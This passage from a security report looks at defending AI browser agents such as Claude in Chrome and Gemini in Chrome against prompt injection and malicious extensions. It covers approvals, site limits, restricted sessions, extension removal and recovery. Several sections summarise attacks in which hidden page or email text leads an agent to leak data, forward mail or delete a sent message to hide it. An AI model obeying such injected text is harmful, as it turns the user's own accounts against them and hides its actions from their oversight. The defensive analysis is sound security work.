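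Signatures would help only if other extensions couldn't get the secret used to make them. If the signing code ran on claude.ai, a rogue script in the same page might copy the secret or make the page sign a forged request. Anthropic could keep the secret on its server, but a rogue script could still use the user's logged-in session to get a signature from it. So the user would have to confirm the request somewhere that other extensions can't control, such as the side panel or Anthropic's phone app.

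A website could then suggest a task without being able to start it. The panel would show the proposed task, and the user would press a button there to start it. This would add one click to Anthropic's introduction for new users, which seems a minor inconvenience. If a task must start while nobody is present, the user would need to approve it in the panel when setting it up.

Browser makers could also keep other extensions out of the page that gives an agent its orders. Chrome already prevents extensions from changing its settings pages and the Chrome Web Store. For a built-in agent, the browser's maker can add a similar restriction to the agent's panel. The restriction should follow Unit 42's distinction between a tab and a panel, so that people can still use ad blockers and password managers when they open the website in an ordinary tab.

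Anthropic can't impose such a rule on other extensions, because Claude in Chrome is itself only an extension. Google would have to give agent extensions a way to protect their trusted pages. Companies can already get part of this protection by using Chrome's policies to block other extensions from claude.ai on employees' computers.

Approvals need a similar fix. LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. If a user agrees to share a particular file with a colleague, the background code should check the file and the recipient against that approval before it acts. A forged or repeated "yes" would then not authorize any new action. The user would still have to notice if the recipient's name was wrong.

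## Approvals and limits designed for agents

Even an approval request that covers one exact action protects users only if they read it before agreeing. Agent developers therefore also set limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Some of these limits rely on a model's judgment, but the strongest apply regardless of what the model decides.

### Asking before each action

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Skip mode, it doesn't ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. In Auto mode, the default in the current side panel, Claude relies on the action classifier. If the classifier blocks a step, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic suggests watching closely or switching to Manual mode for work that involves money,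 important files or messages sent in the user's name.

At each Manual prompt, the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Allowing the whole website removes most later prompts, but Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorization.

Anthropic also requires explicit permission for some actions in every mode, including permanent deletion. It used to ban permanent deletion, and it still bans purchases, financial trades and creating accounts. The change lets Claude empty a user's trash, but it replaces a firm limit with a prompt that the user may approve without thinking.

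It isn't clear how these rules fit with Skip mode, in which Claude supposedly never stops to ask. Anthropic's guide also doesn't specify which rules the extension's code enforces and which depend on the model's training. Only the rules enforced in code would hold if a page misled the model.

### Approval fatigue

Suppose a user in Manual mode asks Claude to file an expense. Claude opens an email, downloads the receipt, opens the expense site, starts a claim, fills in four fields, attaches the receipt and submits the claim. That could mean ten prompts. The last matters far more than most of the others, but by then the user has approved nine harmless steps and has little reason to expect the tenth to be different.

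When Anthropic announced its pilot, SiliconANGLE (2025) warned that users asked to confirm actions eventually develop "automation bias" and stop questioning what the software proposes. That is plausible, but no published study seems to have measured how often users of browser agents approve harmful actions. The closest evidence is from studies of other prompts, such as the Android study in which few participants paid attention to permissions.

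*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a much larger study of more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox, had more encouraging results. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They were less careful with warnings about a site's encryption, continuing past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's.

So people do heed some warnings, and the wide range suggests that a warning's design and subject affect how often they do. This supports the usual reply to the fatigue argument, that an agent should ask rarely and only before something serious. But a malware warning interrupts people on their way to a page they can often do without, while an agent's prompt asks them to allow a step in a task they requested. Refusing may mean doing the work themselves, so they will probably approve an agent's prompts more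 readily than they ignore malware warnings.

Google chose fewer prompts for Gemini in Chrome, the browser's built-in agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, it "will try to pause" and either get the user's permission or have the user finish the step.

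Chrome compares each address with a fixed list of sensitive sites, so that prompt doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Recognizing a consequential action on an arbitrary page is harder, which is presumably why Parker wrote "try." If the software misses one, even a careful user gets no chance to refuse it. Asking less often therefore reduces fatigue but makes each missed prompt more harmful.

If the model writes the summary shown in an approval prompt, a misled model may describe a payment to an attacker as the payment the user wanted. A safer design would have ordinary code copy the amount and recipient from the form into the prompt.

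### Approving a plan

In Manual mode, the older Claude in Chrome side panel, which some business customers still have, shows the user a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out without asking again, unless it needs to use another site or take a sensitive step, such as downloading a file. The newer panel shows no plan, and Claude asks before each action.

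With the plan, the user makes one decision at the start, when they are most likely to be paying attention. Claude also writes the plan before reading most of the pages involved, so text on those pages can't influence the list of sites. The exception is the tab open when the task begins. Claude takes a screenshot of that tab, so hostile text there could affect the plan.

Plans are also inherently vague. A reasonable-sounding plan like "Read the new emails and answer the urgent ones" would cover a reply that gives a stranger confidential information. Per-action prompts could catch that reply, if the user read it. Neither kind of approval is reliable alone, and Zenity's attack on Claude worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

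### Blocking kinds of sites

Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from adult sites and known pirated content. According to SiliconANGLE, it also blocked financial sites during the 2025 pilot. Claude now asks for permission before opening financial sites.

Blocking categories of sites doesn't require the user's attention, and if ordinary code enforces the block, injected text can't override it. But someone has to put each site in the right category, and Anthropic admits it has probably missed some. A page that contains an attack may also look like any other page, and the data worth stealing is often in email or a shared drive, which people want the agent to use.

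Anthropic handles many of these cases with advice. It strongly discourages using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Many people probably don't follow all of this advice, because they would lose much of an agent's usefulness in an office.

Anthropic also suggests running the agent in a separate Chrome profile, with its own logins and no access to sensitive accounts. If the agent is misled, it then has no bank session to abuse. This protection lasts only as long as the user doesn't log in to a sensitive account in that profile for convenience.

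Companies can replace a list of forbidden sites with a list of permitted ones, which is safer because a site nobody thought to list stays blocked. Anthropic does this for organizations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Claude in Chrome is off by default for these organizations. Even after an owner turns it on, the extension can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

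### Limiting each task to certain sites

A company's list still has to cover everything its employees do with the agent, so an agent filing an expense could open the customer database if the list includes it for another task. Google's December 2025 design for Gemini in Chrome sets narrower limits for each task.

In this design, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets, the model that plans the task proposes sites to use. A separate gating function decides which of their origins are relevant. It can make an origin read-only, so that the agent can see its content, or read-writable, so that the agent can also click and type there. Chrome doesn't show the model any frames, such as advertisements, that come from other origins.

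Parker's example is a task that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be in the read-only set and the shop in the read-writable set. If a comment under the recipe told the agent to open the user's mail, the mail site would be in neither set. The agent could still pass information from the recipe site to the shop, because the task requires it.

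The limit would be weak if a hostile page could make Chrome add more sites, so Google keeps page content away from the function that approves new sites. Before the agent moves to a new site, a version of Google's User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant. The critic is a separate model that compares proposed actions with the user's goal. It receives only a limited description of each action, without unfiltered text from the page.

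By contrast, the automated check in Anthropic's Auto mode can see the latest screenshot. The screenshot may help it recognize that a button deletes a file, but can also contain text meant to mislead it. Google's critic is harder to attack directly but may approve a harmful click because its description looks harmless.

Web addresses can also leak data. A misled model could make up an address containing the user's private information, and the site's owner would receive that information when the browser requested the page. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule that limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

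The first version was weaker than the full design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set, which suggests that Chrome limited where the agent could click and type but not everything it could read. Google has since launched the agent as auto browse, which Tabriz presented in *The new era of browsing* as a feature for complex, multi-step work. In April 2026, Bawa reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that Google was adjusting the defenses based on real use.

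The latest description, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), states that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task. It doesn't mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added it.

Independent tests from early 2026 show why what agents can read needs a limit too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven products. In their attack, a malicious page embeds a frame from a sensitive site where the user is logged in. When the user asks the agent to summarize the page, injected text leads the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it into a form, which sends it to the attacker.

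The researchers carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for it, so a successful prompt injection could have had the same result. The attack requires the sensitive site to allow other sites to display it in a frame, which many banks don't. But a malicious advertisement can also use the attack to steal from the page around it.

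Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude in Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert scripts into pages. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less but kept sites better separated. Microsoft partly funded the work, though that wouldn't explain the good results for Brave and Firefox. Anthropic had not replied to the researchers when they published.

An agent extension could keep its own list of sites for each task, as Claude's older panel does with its plan. But Chrome would still give the extension access to every site the user had accepted, and a malicious update could remove the list. The maker of a built-in agent can have the browser withhold the data from the agent.

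### Enforcing rules outside the model

A list of allowed sites can't let an agent read a user's files while preventing it from deleting them, because both happen on the same site. The browser may not be able to tell the button that opens a file from the one that deletes it. But the requests it sends to the site's server usually differ, and a program can check them before they are sent.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built on this principle. For each website, the system uses a map that links the browser's network requests to actions people would recognize, such as sending a message. The website's owner can write rules about those actions, and the system selects and adapts rules to suit the user's request. It then blocks any network request that the rules don't allow, regardless of the model's output.

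The researchers built the system as a browser extension that works with different agents. They reported that its rules blocked several kinds of prompt injection attack and barely slowed the browser. Making the maps is likely to be a greater burden than the slowdown, because someone has to write one for each site and correct it when the site changes. A small company's supplier portal may never get one. A model also helps choose the rules, so an error at that stage could let the agent do too much, although the web page can't change the rules once they are in place.

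When Claude is used with the 1Password integration, the password manager fills in the login, so Claude never receives the password or one-time code. Google also prevents its model from directly accessing saved passwords. An agent can't reveal a password it never received, but it can still misuse the account once it is logged in.

Chrome also applies some company rules to agents. According to Berschadski, if an employee isn't allowed to view or export certain data, that employee's agent can't either. This prevents the agent from gaining extra rights, but an attacker can still trick it into misusing the rights it has (the "confused deputy" problem).

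### The restricted-session proposal

These controls belong to particular products. In November 2026, Google engineers proposed a mechanism that any browser could adopt. It would extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets a program control a browser remotely. W3C's draft standard, *WebDriver BiDi*, defines the protocol and has editors from Google and Mozilla.

The protocol began as a tool for automated software testing. A tester controls both the program and the browser, so the protocol relies on full trust between the two and gives the program almost unlimited control. This is risky when the program is an AI agent in a person's everyday browser. Google's engineers pointed out that many agents already use low-level protocols or test settings that give them unrestricted access without user supervision, according to Europa Press's *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir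 las acciones* (2026).

The proposal adds a restricted session, in which the agent starts with default access only and must request anything more. An access list records what it may do:

| Entry in the list | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Origins | The sites the agent may visit |
| Commands | The instructions it may send to the browser, such as a click |
| Events | The notices it may receive from the browser, such as a report that a page has loaded |

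The limit on events matters because an agent that received notices about every tab could learn a lot without opening any of them. Each permission can apply to the whole session or only to certain tabs, so a user could let an agent click in a shopping tab while keeping it out of a mail tab in the same window.

The user or the browser decides whether to grant each permission request. The browser can mark the tabs that an AI is operating, and the user can revoke a permission, pause the session or stop the agent. IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to look for products on a shopping site but not to open an outside payment site.

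The engineers acknowledge that if the agent has permission to click on a page, the browser can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data. The access list is therefore good at controlling which sites the agent can use but poor at controlling what it does on them. If websites labeled their dangerous buttons in a standard way, the browser could require a separate approval for those buttons. A check on network requests, as in *ceLLMate*, could cover some of the sites that don't label them.

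The proposal also doesn't solve approval fatigue. If the browser asks about every origin, command and event, users will presumably approve whole groups of permissions without understanding them. The browser would have to make most of these decisions itself or combine them into a question the user can answer, such as whether the agent may fill in forms on a particular site.

The work is still at the prototype stage, and Google hasn't decided whether to release it in Chrome. It also wouldn't automatically cover agent extensions. Claude in Chrome, for example, controls the browser through a separate route, the debugger permission. Restricted sessions would help only if Chrome offered them to extensions and developers accepted less power than they have now.

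### Filing an expense from an email

An employee receives a hotel receipt by email and asks an agent to file it as an expense. Google intends auto browse for this sort of work, and The Decoder lists expense reports among its tasks. The job needs two sites and only a few actions:

| Site | What the agent needs to do | What it doesn't need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Webmail | Read one message and its receipt | Send, forward or delete mail, or change settings |
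| Expense site | Create a claim, fill it in, attach the receipt and submit it | Edit old claims or change the account that receives repayments |

The agent can have read-only access to the webmail site if the employee opens the message and saves the receipt before starting the agent. Otherwise the agent needs permission to click in the mailbox to open the message, and that permission also covers the delete button.

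Now suppose the email contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the model follows them. The table compares a list that gives the agent full use of both sites with one that makes webmail read-only, assuming the browser enforces the list.

| What the attacker tries | Full use of both sites | Webmail read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Open the employee's bank or shared drive | Stopped | Stopped |
| Send data to the attacker's own website | Stopped | Stopped |
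| Forward private mail to the attacker | Possible | Stopped |
| Delete messages | Possible | Stopped |
| Copy private text from the email into the claim | Possible | Possible |
| Claim the wrong amount | Possible | Possible |
| Delete an earlier claim | Possible | Possible |
| Change the account that receives repayments | Possible | Possible |

Either list stops the agent from reaching the employee's other accounts, where a single bad email could do the most damage. The read-only rule removes two other serious harms, but it may not confine the agent to one message, because every message in the mailbox has the same origin and the agent might be able to open another by its web address.

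The remaining harms involve the expense site, where the agent must be able to type and click. A rule that checks network requests could stop the agent from deleting old claims or changing the repayment account, since this task never requires either. It couldn't detect a wrong amount, because a request to submit $840 has the same form as one to submit $480.

That leaves one good place for a prompt, just before the agent submits the claim. The prompt should show the completed fields next to the receipt, along with the account that will receive the money. The employee would then make a single decision, with the information needed to spot a wrong amount or private text in the notes. The employee may still approve a claim with a fake receipt, as could happen with a claim filed by hand.

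## Finding, removing and recovering from a bad extension

An extension can turn bad without anyone noticing, even with limits like these. Once someone notices, removing it from the store fixes only part of the problem, because copies stay in people's browsers and attackers keep whatever they have already taken.

### Who notices

Security firms uncovered most of the malicious extensions described so far, though Trust Wallet's users noticed missing money and Cyberhaven found its own hijacked release in under a day. But the well-known cases are a small part of what Google removes. Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 extensions that Google had labeled as malware and found that VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them. If outside firms had found most of these, VirusTotal would probably have had records of more of them. So Google seems to find the majority itself, while outsiders find many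 of the serious ones that it misses.

Stores can act quickly once someone reports a problem. Chaudhry and colleagues told Microsoft about seven malicious Edge extensions on December 16, 2025. Within a day, Microsoft had confirmed and removed five of them, which had about 56,000 users. Without such a report, a bad extension can stay up much longer. Eleven extensions had stayed in Edge's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions. One of them, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", copied its users' Facebook cookies every two days.

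Something similar happened with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI coding agents. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and the registries that listed them removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Finding malicious items seems to take much longer than removing them.

### How long they stay listed

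Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) made the main measurement of this delay in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* Google doesn't archive deleted extensions, so they used ChromeStats, which records the store's contents every day. Their data included 10,426 extensions that Google removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023, and 15,404 that it removed for breaking other rules. They added 184 extensions in which earlier researchers had found security flaws.

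These extensions had just over 346 million users in total. The malware had 280 million, the other rule-breaking extensions 63 million and the flawed ones 3 million. Someone who had two of the extensions counts twice, and the store counts active browsers rather than people. But the researchers used each extension's user count at removal, which leaves out anyone who had already uninstalled it. Google's malware label also covers many wallpaper extensions, so the total is a better guide to the size of the problem than to the number of people harmed.

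The extensions containing malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. The vulnerable versions of the flawed extensions had been available for an average of 1,248 days, or almost three and a half years. Hsu and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because an extension may have had the same problem before its last update. They are usually right, but if an extension's server became malicious only after that update, the figure includes time when the extension was harmless. The longest-lived malware, TeleApp, was removed eight and a half years after its last update.

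Moreno and colleagues got a similar result with their own collection. They estimated that Google took a median of 282 days to remove malware after the offending version was released. Of all the extensions Google took down for breaking its rules, only 13% were gone within a month.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Google's 2015 report that it removed half of malicious extensions within 25 minutes. Both later studies relied on daily snapshots, which can miss an extension that lasts only a few hours, and this may explain part of the difference. Google may catch many malicious extensions almost immediately but take months to find the rest.

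Users' ratings wouldn't have helped much. About half the malware had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of nearly five out of five, the same as harmless extensions.

Flawed extensions can last even longer because their developers may have abandoned them. About half of those with known flaws were still in the store and still vulnerable two years after researchers disclosed the problems.

### What happens to installed copies

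When a store removes an extension, nobody new can install it from there, but existing copies remain. The 2023 blog post *how malicious extensions hide running arbitrary code* described a group of malicious extensions that Google had removed from its store but apparently hadn't yet blocked in the Chrome browsers where they were installed.

Chrome responds differently depending on why an extension left the store. According to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*, Chrome automatically disables extensions that Google has marked as malware. If the developer withdrew the extension, or Google removed it for another violation, Chrome shows a warning, and the user can remove the extension or hide the warning. Chrome doesn't show the warning while the developer has time to fix the problem or appeal, which is fair to honest developers but leaves users uninformed.

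Google's label therefore matters. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 3% of removed Chrome extensions were labeled malware and 72% had no published reason, a group that includes extensions their own developers withdrew. Google removed one extension in July 2024 without giving a reason and labeled it malware only in March 2025. If Chrome waited for the label, installed copies could have kept running for those eight months.

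Remote disabling protects people who never read warnings, but a mistake can affect millions of users. In August 2026, Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users. Chrome and Brave disabled it for some people, and Brave warned that it might be unsafe. Its developer said the cause was a copyright dispute and that Google was working with him to restore it, according to Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026). Under the policy Google described for Chrome 117, a dispute like this should have led only to a warning, so Chrome may have become stricter since. False alarms could also lead people to ignore real ones or look for an unofficial copy that is malicious.

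Disabling an extension may not stop it either. One of the DataSpii extensions kept sending browsing data after the browser's maker had disabled it. Removed extensions can also return. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* describes an AI sidebar that OX Security caught copying chats in December 2025. Google removed it in January 2026, but the security company Netskope later found it reaching companies' browsers again through Google's distribution system.

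When someone hijacks a legitimate extension, a clean update is often better than removal. It replaces the malicious code and lets people keep using the extension, as Trust Wallet's did. But the developer first has to regain control of the store account, and the update still has to reach each browser.

### Controls for workplaces

A company that manages its employees' browsers can act against a bad extension before the store does. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* explains that an administrator can block an extension or have Chrome uninstall it. The administrator can also set a minimum version, and Chrome then disables any older copy. This is useful once a fix exists, though employees can't use the extension until their copies update.

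A stricter company can block all extensions except those on an approved list. According to Android Enterprise Community, employees can then press a button to request another one. Someone has to evaluate each request while the employee waits. Approval can also go out of date, because Chrome's policies identify an extension by its ID, which stays the same after a sale. A buyer can therefore inherit the company's approval along with the users.

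The *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a setting that automatically disables extensions whose risk scores are too high. The scores come from Spin.AI and LayerX, and Google scheduled a gradual release of the setting for Chrome 148. This saves work, but it gives firms that sell extension security a say in which extensions employees can use.

Administrators can also block an extension, including an agent, from a sensitive site such as the payroll system. The block stops the extension from inserting scripts into the site, reading its cookies or altering its traffic. Chrome ignores any entries beyond the first 100 in a list, so a large company might not be able to list every sensitive site. It would do better to block sites broadly and allow the few that the agent needs, because an allowed site overrides a block.

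Companies can also pin an extension, which keeps it at one version until an administrator approves a newer one. Pinning the version before Cyberhaven's malicious release would have protected a company from it. But pinning also delays good updates. A company that had pinned Claude in Chrome in December 2025 would have kept the ShadowPrompt flaw after Anthropic fixed it in January, until someone changed the pin. Google's *Pin Chrome app or extension updates* warns that administrators who forget a pin can miss critical security updates.

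Pinning doesn't make it easy to undo a bad update. For an extension from the Chrome Web Store, an administrator can choose only the latest version or one the company has already pinned. Google says Chrome's safety check, which warns users about risky extensions, skips pinned ones. A company that pins an agent extension therefore needs someone to follow the extension's security announcements and roll out urgent fixes the same day.

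Attackers can also use these workplace controls on home computers, where malware can set a policy that installs an extension and prevents the user from removing it. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) say that Chrome now disables such extensions on unmanaged computers even for violations less serious than malware, although the user still can't uninstall them. *Chrome to Block Policy-Abusing Extensions on Personal Devices* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Google was working on further protection against forced extensions that take over the search engine or new-tab page.

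### Ending the attacker's access

Uninstalling a malicious extension stops its code, but the attacker may have gained access that doesn't depend on it:

| What the attacker may have | What ends it |
|---|---|
| A copied session cookie | Signing out of every session in the account's settings |
| A password the user typed | Choosing a new password after removing the extension |
| Approval for an outside application | Revoking the application's access in the account's settings |
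| A mail-forwarding rule or a shared file | Finding and undoing each change |

The user has to remove the extension before changing any passwords, because a malicious extension that can read the contents of the browser's requests will give the attacker the new password too. In their 2022 data, Gautam and colleagues found 4,169 Chrome extensions that could read the contents of any request the browser sent, including 19 with at least half a million users. Changing passwords on another device is safer, as is checking whether Chrome has copied the extension to the user's other computers.

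Changing a password doesn't necessarily end existing sessions or cancel an application's access, so a lasting token like the one in Koi's ShadowPrompt demonstration could still work afterward.

After an agent extension is compromised, the user's account with the agent's maker needs the same treatment. An attacker with the user's claude.ai session might read old conversations or, as Weizman showed with Dispatch, send a task to another computer. Claude in Chrome can also run scheduled tasks, so the user should look for any they didn't create.

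Chrome now lets a website tie a session to one device, which makes a stolen cookie much harder to use elsewhere. Google began releasing this for Windows in Chrome 145, and the Mac version followed in Chrome 147. The protection works only on websites that adopt it, and it doesn't stop a hijacked agent that works inside the victim's own browser, because the session is then on the right device.

### Working out what the agent did

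The hardest part of recovery may be working out which actions the user took. Suppose a contract was shared with an outsider from an employee's online storage account. The storage company's log would list the employee's usual computer and network whether the employee, an honest agent or a hijacked agent had shared it.

The agent's own record can help. The user can read the conversation in Claude in Chrome's side panel, and Anthropic's servers also receive it, along with the screenshots. If the conversation shows that the employee asked only for a summary of the contract, the sharing was probably unauthorized. But the servers may not keep everything they receive, and an employer can examine what remains there only if Anthropic gives it access.

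A hijacked extension could falsify the record in the side panel or leave out its own actions. Browser history isn't dependable either, since Zenity showed that an attacker could plant false entries there. Logs from the websites where the agent acted are better evidence, because the extension can't rewrite them unless the site allows it. They may still be incomplete. In LayerX's ClaudeBleed test, Claude deleted an email after sending it, so the sent folder would not have shown it.

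Chrome may give employers another source of evidence. Google listed a connection between Chrome's extension reports and Google's security-monitoring service in Chrome 131. In March 2026, it listed a planned feature for reporting what extensions do to page contents. Such reports could show security staff that an extension had acted on the storage site at 2:14. Staff would still need to know what the employee had asked for, because an agent working as intended also changes pages routinely.

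A useful log would therefore connect each action to the request that led to it. It would record where the request came from (the side panel, a website or a schedule), what the agent did, whether the user approved it, and which versions of the extension and model were running. The log should be somewhere the extension can add entries but not change old ones.

Such a log would contain a lot of private information, particularly if it included screenshots. An employer could use it to watch staff, and a thief could learn as much from it as from the accounts themselves. Keeping the list of actions for months but deleting the screenshots after a few days would be a reasonable compromise, though investigators would have less evidence if the hijacking went unnoticed for a long time.

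### Stopping the agent from the server

An agent's maker can respond faster than an extension store if the model runs on the maker's servers. A fixed version can take a long time to reach an agent extension that is rarely idle, but Anthropic could stop Claude in Chrome at its next step by refusing the extension's requests to its servers. This should be technically simple because the extension already identifies itself to those servers.

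A maker could also switch off one feature, such as scheduled tasks, or refuse requests from versions with a known flaw. It has to prepare for this in advance, because a server can't turn off something the extension does by itself. Sometimes a fix to other software is enough. ShadowPrompt stopped working against old versions of Claude in Chrome once Arkose Labs fixed its CAPTCHA.

If the attack came through a changed model or system prompt, the maker has to make the repair on its servers, where it can restore the earlier model or prompt for everyone at once.

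A shutdown would interrupt honest users too, perhaps halfway through submitting a form. The maker also has to be willing to stop its own product on early and uncertain evidence. Companies that use the agent shouldn't have to depend on the maker's decision, so their administrators need their own way to turn it off. Google planned a policy for Chrome's built-in agent that controls auto browse separately from the rest of Gemini. OpenClaw runs on people's own machines, so its developers may have no central way to stop it.

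A server shutdown works best when no one has tampered with the extension's code. If an attacker has replaced the code, the new version can connect to a different model or steal cookies without using a model. The maker can cut off its own model within minutes, but the malicious extension keeps its access to web pages until the browser disables it, an update replaces it or the user removes it.
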